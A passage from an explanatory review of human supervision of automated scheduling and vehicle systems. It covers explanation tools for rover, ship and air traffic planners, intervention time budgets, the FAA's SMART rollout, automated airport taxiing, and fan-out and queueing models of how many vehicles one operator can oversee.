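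The tool then looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met. It works out when each constraint would allow the task, then checks every pair for a shared period that is long enough, then every group of three, and so on. Suppose a drilling task takes 30 minutes and must happen between 10:00 and 12:00. The rover's arm is free until 11:00 and again from 14:00. The task must also wait for a photograph that will be ready at 11:15.

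| Constraints | When they all allow the task |
|---|---|
| Time window and arm | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Time window and photograph | 11:15 to 12:00 |
| Arm and photograph | From 14:00 |
| All three | Never |

The conflict arises only when all three constraints apply. The planners can resolve it by taking the photograph by 10:30, freeing the arm from 11:15 to 11:45, or extending the time window to 14:30. Checking every combination of many constraints could take a very long time, but Agrawal and colleagues found that the smallest conflicting set in realistic plans never had more than three constraints.

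Some tasks pass this test and still fail because of a limit on the whole plan, such as the battery's minimum charge. Planners can then click on the energy timeline to list everything that has used power so far, largest first. In one published screen, heating the rover's mobility system used about 836,000 watt-seconds, while the largest entry unrelated to heating or keeping the computer awake used 4,200. The scheduler adds the heating tasks itself, so a planner who looked only at tasks people had entered would have missed the main cause.

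Science planners tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. They could usually tell what to change from its short notes alone, although people without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar and needed training. Agrawal and colleagues report this as user feedback, without a measured comparison. The planners were also preparing schedules for the rover to carry out later, whereas a port supervisor has to understand a schedule that is already running.

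The rover's own planner began primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). It builds a new schedule when, for example, a task fails or ends far enough ahead of or behind schedule, according to slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025). An explanation prepared on Earth may therefore describe a schedule that the rover has since replaced.

### Comparing a decision with its alternative

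Operators also ask why the scheduler included a task, or why it chose one assignment over another. *Why Not?* (2026) presents a method for answering these questions about satellite schedules by forcing the alternative into the plan. To explain why order *a* is in the schedule, the software replaces it with order *b*, solves the problem again and reports how much value the schedule loses. It also lists the constraints around *a* that have no slack left, such as full data storage.

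Applied to the two cranes, this method would force vehicle 1 to go to crane A and show a total of 7 minutes instead of 4. A supervisor who wanted to send the nearest vehicle would see immediately that this would add 3 minutes. If the lane were closed but the scheduler's map didn't show the closure, the explanation would still give totals of 7 and 4, because it would use the same map. A more useful explanation would also list the journey times behind the totals. A supervisor who knew about the closure could then see that the two-minute trip to crane A was wrong.

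*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 Terranova employees revised schedules after last-minute changes, with an explanation tool or by hand. They worked faster and produced better schedules with the tool, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the tool's calculations. The study also counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, so it could not show whether employees would notice an error in the tool's model.

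Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried a similar comparison on people who supervise a ship's collision-avoidance software. The software gives each possible course a cost, the sum of separate parts for factors such as collision risk, compliance with the rules at sea and speed changes. For a proposed course τ* and an alternative τ′, the explanation gives the proposal's greatest advantage, which is the part *f* for which f(τ′) − f(τ*) is largest.

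This makes the explanation short but one-sided. Suppose the proposed course scores 2 for collision risk and 6 for deviation from the route, while the alternative scores 9 and 1. The proposal wins because its total is lower, 8 against 10. The explanation would mention its seven-point advantage in collision risk but omit its five-point disadvantage in deviation. A supervisor with a good reason to stay close to the route would want to know both.

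Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They generally found that the comparisons helped them understand the software's aims, but they were less sure that the information was enough to base a decision on. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation of a simple encounter because the drawn course was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request, which seems sensible. However, the study cannot establish how much the explanations helped, because it had only four participants and they always had explanations available.

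In one encounter with two other ships, three of the four officers declined the software's proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the usual rules. The software could not communicate with other ships, so its explanation compared courses but did not include the option those officers preferred.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own

A scheduler could also be easier to understand if it solved problems the way its supervisor would, a match that Carl Westin calls "strategic conformance". *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which 16 air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. In a later session, they received advice they believed came from automation. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions, and the other half replayed a colleague's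 different but workable ones. The researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the exit points so that the controllers would not recognise the situations.

| Controllers' response | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Acceptance differed by 18.4 percentage points (F(1,15) = 10.6, p = 0.005), which gives a partial eta squared of 10.6 / (10.6 + 15), or 0.41. The effect therefore explains 41% of the variation that remains after removing other effects and stable differences between controllers, which is large by the usual standards. The same calculation gives 0.39 for the difference in response time.

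Complex traffic raised acceptance almost as much as familiar advice did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated it fully. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people understand the advice or that they have stopped checking it. The experiment cannot show which, because all the advice resolved the conflict and controllers' ability to reject bad advice was not tested.

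The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. To investigate why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave each of 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times in a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Ten were consistent across all four runs by at least one of the study's classifications, such as which aircraft they moved, but only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Westin's later analysis found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether an aircraft should pass in front of or behind another, but inconsistent about the exact turn. A replay could therefore differ from what the same controller would have done that day.

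Westin, Borst and colleagues tested the idea with machine learning in a larger experiment, part of the MAHALO project (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The advice imitated the individual controller, imitated the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences. The display showed the advised heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

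In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed with the optimised advice more than with the personal or group advice. They also changed the planned distance between the aircraft less after optimised advice, by an average of 0.54 nautical miles compared with 1.62 after personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred both the personal and the group advice to the optimised advice. Showing more information on the display had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be slightly less favourable.

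Part of the explanation is that the personal advice was not closely tailored to each controller. There were too few data to train a stable model for each one, so the researchers based the advice on patterns in a handful of earlier solutions, and most controllers' solutions had varied. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, letting aircraft pass about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers tended to respond better when this distance was closer to their own preference. The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the Italian results suggest the narrower conclusion that people accept advice more readily when it matches the particular features they care about.

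Imitating the supervisor can make a schedule less efficient. Software that imitated the supervisor at crane A would send the nearest vehicle, and the supervisor would recognise the choice and probably approve it quickly, despite the longer total driving time. The software would also overlook the same things as the supervisor, so neither would be likely to catch the other's mistakes. Westin warns that a personalised system can influence trust regardless of how well it performs, and thinks the approach may be most useful when an organisation is introducing new automation.

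Westin, Borst and colleagues propose a compromise in which controllers set a few important values, particularly the distance between aircraft, and an optimiser decides the rest. The deck planner's rankings work in a similar way. This seems a better use of personal preference than copying whole solutions, provided that the operator can see the drawbacks of a preferred value. For example, an operator who asks for longer gaps between trains should also see the extra delay.

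### When explanations take time or mislead

Explanations take some of an operator's attention away from the traffic. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 expert and student controllers an algorithm's solution in three ways. A plain display drew the new routes and the instructions for each aircraft. A heat map added the safe and dangerous areas the algorithm explored. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with alternatives and the latest moment to act.

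Participants reported understanding the plain display better than the storyboard (p = 0.030), and they found it more acceptable than the storyboard or the heat map. In the final discussions, all the experts preferred it because it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Some students liked the heat map because it left room for their own solution. The study measured self-reported understanding and did not test whether participants could spot a faulty solution. The plain display was also the most familiar, which may have raised its ratings.

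Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that well-designed explanations can also increase acceptance while concealing automation errors. Some controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study feared that, once they trusted such a tool, they would carry out its suggestions without checking them. Students also said that an unfamiliar solution made them doubt their own. That doubt is useful if the algorithm is right, but a student who abandons a correct solution also discards the knowledge that made human oversight worthwhile.

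The most recent work, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that the amount of planning an automated system does affects how hard its display is to read. Controllers thought aloud while watching two automated systems handle simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both displays highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced a decision, and Falcon's also drew complete plans.

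The highlighting let controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which the controllers considered negligible. Falcon's plans contained more information, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret". The study is preliminary, but explanations of any schedule can become hard to interpret. An optimiser is useful because it considers many tasks together, so a full explanation of one assignment may have to include many others. Highlighting only the tasks that affected the assignment would be a practical start. At the port, selecting vehicle 2 would also highlight vehicle 1 and crane B.

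Controllers who could follow a system's reasoning still lost trust in it when it repeatedly failed to make the early plan they expected of a competent colleague. Calibrated trust should fall in such cases, so designers should not judge an explanation by how often people accept the system's advice.

Detailed explanations may be more useful when nobody has to decide immediately. Controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study saw potential for them in training. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that lets controllers replay each conflict, the strategy the software chose and the resulting changes to the plan. Instructors can use it after an exercise to see how one conflict led to another. A supervisor who had learned in this way how a scheduler usually behaves might need less explanation during a shift.

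For live operations, Mussi and colleagues describe a railway system in which dispatchers and software explore new schedules together. The software can check the dispatcher's plan, and the dispatcher can check the software's plan against information the software lacks. The software's plan can then be compared with the dispatcher's own idea instead of an imitation of it. Mussi and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and have not tested it with dispatchers. They also note that railway emergencies can require decisions within minutes, and each round of suggestions and checks uses some of that time.

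## How much time there is to intervene: evidence from aviation

Reading an explanation and checking an alternative both take time, and a supervisor has a limited amount of it. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a bad decision and the moment when nobody can usefully change it any more. Within the window, the supervisor has to notice the sign, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and carry out the change. Whatever remains is spare time:

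spare time = time until the decision is fixed − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to carry out the change)

Suppose a scheduler sends an arriving aircraft to a parking stand that is still occupied, and ground staff can prepare another one only if they know within 10 minutes. The controller takes 3 minutes to notice, 4 to find out what is wrong, 1 to choose a different stand and 2 to arrange it. These steps take all 10 minutes, leaving no spare time.

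The four figures are averages, so some cases take longer. If the diagnosis takes 6 minutes, the change comes too late. If the total time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a controller with no spare time on average succeeds only half the time.

| Situation | Time available | Time needed | Spare time | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 min | 10 min | 0 | 50% |
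| An alert cuts noticing to 30 seconds | 10 min | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | 89% |
| A forecast reveals the problem 5 minutes sooner | 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | 99% |
| The link adds 10 seconds each way | 10 min | 10 min 20 s | −20 s | 43% |

The percentages are probably optimistic, since real response times tend to have a long tail. The crew near Cali needed several minutes to work out why their aircraft had turned, and an average response time would have been a poor guide to that delay. A supervisor already dealing with another alert will also take longer to notice a new one.

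In this example diagnosis takes the most time, so a display that halved it would save 2 minutes, nearly as much as the alert saves. The delayed link would lose less than a minute, even in the slowest drone network that Southern simulated, where a message took 50 seconds to go round the ring. A delay of that size matters a great deal if there is only one minute to intervene, but hardly at all if there are two hours.

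### Why the landing order freezes

Air traffic controllers work with an arrival manager, scheduling software whose decisions become fixed at a known point. It estimates when each inbound aircraft could reach the runway, puts the aircraft in order and gives each one a landing time. Its main constraint is the gap between landings, because every aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it that can upset a smaller one.

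Suppose a small aircraft needs a gap of 3 minutes behind a large one, and every other pair needs 2. If four aircraft land in the order large, small, large, small, the last one touches down 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 minutes after the first. Landing both small aircraft first cuts this to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 minutes, but a practical tool also has to limit how long the large aircraft wait as a result.

The software can revise the order whenever its estimates change. When two aircraft are due 10 seconds apart, a slight change in the wind is enough to swap them, and the next update may swap them back. Each swap would require new instructions to pilots and a new plan for the controllers in neighbouring sectors. The arrival manager therefore freezes the order at a set time or distance before landing. After that, only a controller can change the order, by hand.

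A late manual change can cause more delay than it saves. Suppose the controller moves the first large aircraft up one place in the efficient order above, where the landings are at 10:00, 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06. It now lands at 10:02. The small aircraft behind it needs the longer gap and lands at 10:05, and the last of the four lands at 10:07. If ten more aircraft follow with no slack between them, each is also delayed by a minute. The change saves one aircraft 2 minutes and delays the others by a total of 3 + 1 + 10 = 14 minutes.

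The small aircraft also has to absorb its 3-minute delay. An aircraft that is T minutes from landing and has to arrive D minutes later than planned must slow down by a fraction D / (T + D) over the rest of its route. With 90 minutes to go, that is 3/93, or about 3 per cent, which a pilot can manage easily. With 15 minutes to go, it is 3/18, or about 17 per cent, and the controller will probably have to send the aircraft on a longer path. The freeze point is a compromise between the difficulty of late changes and the quality of the forecast, because an order frozen very early would preserve errors that later data could have corrected.

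At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, each stand has a standard pushback path, along which a truck pushes a departing aircraft backwards. Controllers deviate from this path in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of cases to improve the flow of traffic, according to von der Burg and Sharpanskykh, who drew on operational records and interviews for *Exploring Human-Automation Interactions in Next-Generation Airport Surface Movement Operations*.

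These controllers were deviating from a manual, not from a scheduler's plans. The study doesn't report how late the changes came or how each one affected other aircraft, and a pushback path is easier to alter than a landing order. Still, the figure suggests that controllers would routinely change a scheduler's plans by hand. If they changed the same share of plans at an airport with 40 departures an hour, they would make 8 to 12 changes an hour, or one every 5 to 7.5 minutes.

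### Planning hours ahead

Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so a controller who decides everything early to avoid difficult late changes may act on conflicts that would never have occurred. Suppose a forecast made two hours ahead has two aircraft crossing the same point at 14:00, and each could be up to 5 minutes early or late. They could pass as much as 10 minutes apart, and rerouting one of them would then have been unnecessary. Fifteen minutes ahead, the controller knows much better whether there is a conflict but has fewer easy ways to resolve it.

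Early planning is therefore most attractive when the change is small and someone can reverse it later. Moving a departure by a few minutes while the aircraft is still at the gate meets both conditions. With SMART, its new planning system, the FAA is counting largely on this kind of change. It describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and identifies problems "while there is still time and room to address them".

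Officials and the press have given very different figures for how far ahead SMART plans, so this is harder to establish. The Air Current quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in April 2026, when three companies were competing for the contract. The same month, *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (Daleo) quoted Frank Matus, a director at Thales, one of the three. The FAA gave its own figure in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), when it awarded the contract to a rival, Air Space Intelligence, on 22 June.

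| Who | Planning horizon |
|---|---|
| Duffy, in The Air Current | 1.5 to 2 hours before a conflict, where controllers now see it 15 minutes before |
| Matus, in Daleo | From six months to some hours before operation |
| FAA announcement | "days, weeks, and even months in advance" |
| FAA fact sheet | Before departure, with updates through the day; no figure |

The figures need not contradict each other. Months ahead, the software can plan only the airline timetable, because nobody knows the weather. Two hours ahead, it can work with particular flights and current winds. But the official range covers both SMART and its companion system, FMDS, which will also reroute flights around storms in real time, so it can't be read as a specification for SMART alone. Matus was describing the FAA's vision on behalf of a company that did not win the contract. Duffy's two-hour figure, the most concrete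 of the claims, appears in neither official document.

The procedure now in use has more steps than the one Duffy described, in which a controller receives a notice and changes a flight path slightly. Specialists in Washington send a recommendation to the command centre, which passes it to a local manager. If each of the three took 10 minutes, the chain would take 30 minutes, leaving an hour to carry out the change when a forecast comes 90 minutes ahead. A forecast only 15 minutes ahead would come too late, so the present procedure makes sense only if forecasts come early.

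### SMART in operation

Deployment has moved quickly. Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract* reported in June that the 12-year contract was worth $875 million and that the company expected to roll out both systems over the next 12 to 24 months. Pope's (2026) *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* reports that limited operations started on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. The FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, less than five months after the award.

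SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including controller staffing. It recommends routes, departure times and the best order of arrivals, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). If it recommends the arrival order before departure, its advice would come well before any freeze in the landing order, and an arrival manager would still have to settle the final sequence.

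The first uses planned for the FAA's AI air traffic management system leave more time to intervene than the most time-critical control decisions. An FAA adviser said the first demonstration would concentrate on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Two of the three competing vendors, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, said the system would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*.

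The FAA's results so far are modest. The 180 rerouted flights saved a total of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons of fuel over seven weeks. The figures don't show how far ahead SMART made its recommendations, or how many of the problems it predicted would have happened anyway. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether the system has given anyone more time to intervene.

Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, the day after the launch, that the controllers' union, NATCA, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. This matters for timing as well as labour relations, because working controllers know how long it takes to agree on a reroute and pass it to a pilot. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, found many experts sceptical about how the FAA was introducing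 SMART.

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA's November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, Ryan reported. The announcement came 50 days after the launch. If the 90-day evaluation started at launch, it would run until 20 December, so the expansion began well before it ended.

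Air Space Intelligence built an earlier tool, Flyways, with Alaska Airlines, which has used it since 2021. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes dispatchers who look at Flyways' suggestions, try out alternatives and pick a route themselves. The airline says the tool saves about a million gallons of fuel a year. Its dispatchers were sceptical at first but accepted it fairly quickly once they saw the results.

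Sceptics reasonably doubt that this success will carry over to the whole US airspace. An airline dispatcher chooses routes for one company's flights, about 1,500 a day at Alaska. A national planner has to consider whether moving flights out of one crowded sector will overload the next, and airlines with competing interests have to accept its decisions. The Alaska experience is good evidence that people will use a forecast to choose routes earlier, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts stay reliable when thousands of other flights are changing their plans too.

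### Supervising automated taxiing

On the ground, automation may leave controllers minutes to intervene. In 2024, von der Burg and Sharpanskykh described how controllers could supervise software that plans all aircraft movements between runway and stand. They based their cases on historical data and on workshops and interviews with staff from Amsterdam, Paris Charles de Gaulle and Frankfurt, as part of the European project ASTAIR.

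The software gives every aircraft a path with a time for each point, and checks that no two paths conflict. It sends the paths to the flight decks, tracks the aircraft and replans when one of them falls behind. If it can't find a workable plan, it passes the problem to the controller. The controller can also fast-forward the plan to see how traffic will develop. Two versions of the plan can be compared on one map, where a grey line joins each aircraft's old position to its new one.

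The cases follow an imaginary controller at Schiphol. In one, she learns 10 minutes before a departure that passengers are missing and the aircraft will be at least 6 minutes late. She corrects the flight schedule, and the software replans the affected routes. Ten minutes is ample because she has nothing to diagnose and little to decide.

In another case, the controller has much less time. An aircraft is about to land when ground staff report that its stand will stay blocked for 20 minutes, which means it would arrive about 15 minutes too early. The controller asks for alternatives and gets three: another stand, a remote holding point, or a slow detour. After looking at the next half hour of traffic, she rejects all three because the airline would probably refuse the stand, the holding points are full and the taxiways are too busy for a detour. She knows from experience another place where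 the aircraft can wait, so she enters it, checks the new plan and accepts it.

The aircraft would reach its stand in about 5 minutes. The paper gives no times for the controller's actions, but I count—

at 30 seconds for each of about seven steps—three and a half minutes of work. That leaves little room for a second problem or a wrong turn. The way the software produces its options adds to the difficulty. It first calculates quick routes that ignore other traffic, because coordinated routes take longer to compute, and the controller then has to find out for herself which ones the traffic rules out.

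Some of the controls are meant to make the plans easier to follow. At Schiphol, aircraft mostly use the main taxiways in one direction. Software can ignore this custom and save time, but the resulting traffic may be hard for a person to understand, and harder still to take over if the automation fails. Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh therefore let the controller set how closely the software keeps to the standard directions. The software minimizes the total cost of the taxiway segments it uses, and each segment costs

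c_seg = (t + 0.1 × d) × c_TWY

where t is the taxi time in seconds, d is the distance in metres and c_TWY is a penalty for going the non-standard way. Suppose the standard route is 1,500 metres long and takes 150 seconds, for a cost of 300. A shortcut against the usual direction is 1,000 metres long and takes 100 seconds, so it costs 200 times the penalty. The software takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1.5 and the standard route if it is above.

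In simulations based on two days of traffic, penalties above 1.2 made the software keep to the standard directions more closely than the real controllers had. Taxi times rose slightly. That seems worthwhile if a supervisor can understand the traffic at a glance, since diagnosis can take up so much of the time available to intervene. The imaginary controller allows unusual routes when traffic is light and raises the penalty as traffic increases.

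Other controls may be worth less of a supervisor's time. When an aircraft on its way to the runway declares an emergency, the controller sends it back to its stand and can raise its priority over other traffic. Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh simulated such emergencies and found that changing the priority had no significant effect on the route of that aircraft or any other.

This does not show that real controllers could do the job in the time available. The paper assumes that the software works reliably and that the controller is experienced and well trained. The researchers planned experiments with controllers and pilots, and left automation failures to later work. Those failures are the hardest test, because a controller who is out of the loop would have to take over all the traffic at once.

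### When to slow down or stop instead

If a person needs more time to intervene than is available, asking them to act only creates the appearance of a safeguard. The alternatives are to slow the system down, widen its safety margins or stop it.

Slower traffic gives the controller more time to intervene. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second reaches a blocked junction 600 metres ahead in 60 seconds. At half that speed, it takes 120 seconds. A controller who needs 90 seconds to intervene would be too late in the first case but have 30 seconds to spare in the second. The Schiphol design lets the controller lower the speed limit for the whole airport or for one area. The lower limit has to be in place before the trouble starts, so it suits conditions such as fog or doubtful data, when people know that problems are more likely.

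Wider margins reduce the need to intervene. If landings are 2.5 minutes apart when 2 would be enough, an aircraft can be half a minute late without anyone having to reorder the rest. But the runway then handles 24 landings an hour instead of 30, even in hours when nothing goes wrong.

The option to stop the system causes no delay until someone uses it. Suppose a stop causes C minutes of delay, a problem that nobody corrects in time does harm equivalent to L minutes of delay, and the supervisor acts in time with probability p. Leaving the problem to the supervisor has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, ignoring any delay from the correction itself, so it is better than stopping only if p is greater than 1 − C/L. If a stop causes 10 minutes of delay and a failure causes 40, p has to exceed 75 per cent. The controller with no spare time, who succeeds half the time, should therefore stop the system,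 while the one with the alert can try to fix the problem. If the failure is a collision, L is so large that even a 99 per cent chance of acting in time is unlikely to justify leaving the problem to the supervisor.

The rule assumes that stopping is safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop where it is, unless it is crossing an active runway. An aircraft in flight can only circle, and its fuel limits how long it can do so. Much of the stopping in aviation therefore happens before take-off, by keeping aircraft on the ground. Even that can be very disruptive, as travellers found during a ground stop in mid-November 2026. Officials said the stop was unrelated to SMART, according to the Associated Press's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

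If a safe holding action exists, the software can start it immediately and let the supervisor cancel it, much as Porathe proposed for ships. If the supervisor then needs 12 minutes instead of 10, the aircraft waits longer, but somewhere safe.

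## How many decisions one operator can supervise

How long an aircraft waits for its controller depends on how many aircraft the controller supervises and how often they need attention. An aircraft that is holding safely can wait two more minutes, but others may need help during that time.

### From one machine to many

In 2003, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called it fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right:

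fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A vehicle that runs for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 19/1 + 1 = 20. Each vehicle takes up a twentieth of the operator's time, so 20 of them fill it. This only works if each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

Olsen and Goodrich also recognised that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, and so its fan-out, without getting more work done. They noted that operators who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the neglect time in practice. Interactions also take longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember about each one.

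Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits an average of 1 minute for help, the estimate falls from 20 to 19/2 + 1 = 10.5. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs help.

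Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent in the busier session, depending on which software helped the operator. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

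One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes that would spread out the work. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but the result suggests that giving supervisors a schedule to improve can distract them from more urgent work.

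The corrected formula counts the same minutes twice, once as interaction and once as waiting, because a drone in a queue waits while the operator helps another drone. Cummings and Mitchell intended it as a cautious upper limit, not an accurate prediction. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the original fan-out. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "manageable". An extra robot can fill the operator's idle moments and increase the total work done, even if every robot then waits longer.

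Researchers are still revising the estimate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### How waiting grows

Queueing theory shows how quickly waits lengthen as an operator takes on more vehicles. In the simplest model,

utilisation = request rate × handling time

mean wait = utilisation × handling time / (1 − utilisation)

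Suppose each vehicle makes one request every 20 minutes and each request takes an average of 60 seconds to handle. Ten vehicles together then make one request every two minutes, which keeps the operator busy 50 per cent of the time.

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean wait if waiting vehicles make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 60 s | 41 s |
| 14 | 70% | 140 s | 78 s |
| 18 | 90% | 540 s | 140 s |

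In the simple model, increasing the number of vehicles from 10 to 14 adds 80 seconds to the mean wait, and increasing it from 14 to 18 adds another 400 seconds. When the operator has little idle time, a short run of bad luck creates a queue that takes a long time to clear.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one operator answers them in order, always working at the same speed. It also assumes that handling times vary a lot, with many short and a few very long. If every request took exactly 60 seconds, the waits would be half as long.

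The last column of the table drops another assumption, that vehicles keep making requests while they wait, because a stopped car does not reach the next difficult junction. If each vehicle runs for an average of 19 minutes between receiving help and asking again, the mean wait with 18 vehicles is 140 seconds instead of 540. The simple formula overstates the waits in a small, heavily loaded fleet. But the queue is shorter only because the vehicles are doing less work, with nearly two of the 18 standing in it at any moment.

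*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements in control centres for driverless cars. Each operator can look after a fixed set of vehicles, or operators can share the vehicles, with requests going into a queue and the next free operator taking the first one.

For a shared queue, Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses a formula from call centres. If N operators are on duty and the requests keep A of them busy on average, the chance that a new request has to wait is

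P = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + B), where B = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

The mean wait is P × handling time / (N − A), where N is the number of operators, A is the average number who are busy, and P is the probability that a request has to wait. Five operators sharing 70 vehicles have the same ratio of vehicles to operators as one operator with 14, and in both cases operators are busy 70 per cent of the time. With five operators, A is 3.5 and P is 0.38, so the mean wait is about 15 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the operator working alone.

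With a shared queue, however, the next free operator may know nothing about the vehicle. If assessing the situation adds 15 seconds to every request, the operators' utilisation rises to 87.5 per cent and the mean wait to about 85 seconds. Sharing is still quicker than fixed sets in this example, but it loses most of its advantage. Nobody watches any particular vehicle, so operators respond only when a vehicle sends a request, and the shared queue offers no protection against a problem that the software has missed.

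### Too busy and not busy enough

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, one of them by Cummings and a colleague, in which operators performed significantly worse when their utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. This figure is safer as a warning level than as a sharp boundary, because waits in the queueing model lengthen smoothly as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent.

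*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which high utilisation went with longer waits caused by lapses in attention. Adding this relationship to a simulation made its predictions more accurate. An operator who falls behind may therefore become slower to notice new problems, an effect the basic queueing model leaves out.

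These studies used simulated drones and date from 2010 or earlier. No study yet appears to have directly tested the 70 per cent figure on people who assist driverless cars. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) examines the related question of how one remote operator copes with simultaneous requests from several vehicles. Its interface adds a second display showing another vehicle's front camera, so the operator can watch one vehicle while helping the other.

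An average also doesn't show how the load changes over time. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that predicts failures in supervision in real time. A control room could use such forecasts to call in help before decisions start to queue.

Too little work causes different problems. With four vehicles in the example above, the operator's utilisation is 20 per cent and five minutes pass between requests on average. In one drone experiment, operators with very little to do spent most of their time distracted, but they did not necessarily perform worse, unlike the volunteers in the autopilot experiment. The evidence does not support setting a minimum utilisation alongside the 70 per cent maximum.

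Rudin and colleagues recommend breaks and carefully chosen side tasks to keep people alert. A side task that the operator can't drop immediately will delay the next response.

They also argue that no single ratio of operators to vehicles suits every control centre. One way to find a suitable ratio is to measure the mental, visual and other demands on each operator, and reduce the number of vehicles if overload is too frequent. The other is to add vehicles gradually until the whole system starts to fail, then stay below that number. The second method is simpler, but it only finds failures that occur under the test conditions. For example, a trial in normal traffic would not have predicted what happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

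### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

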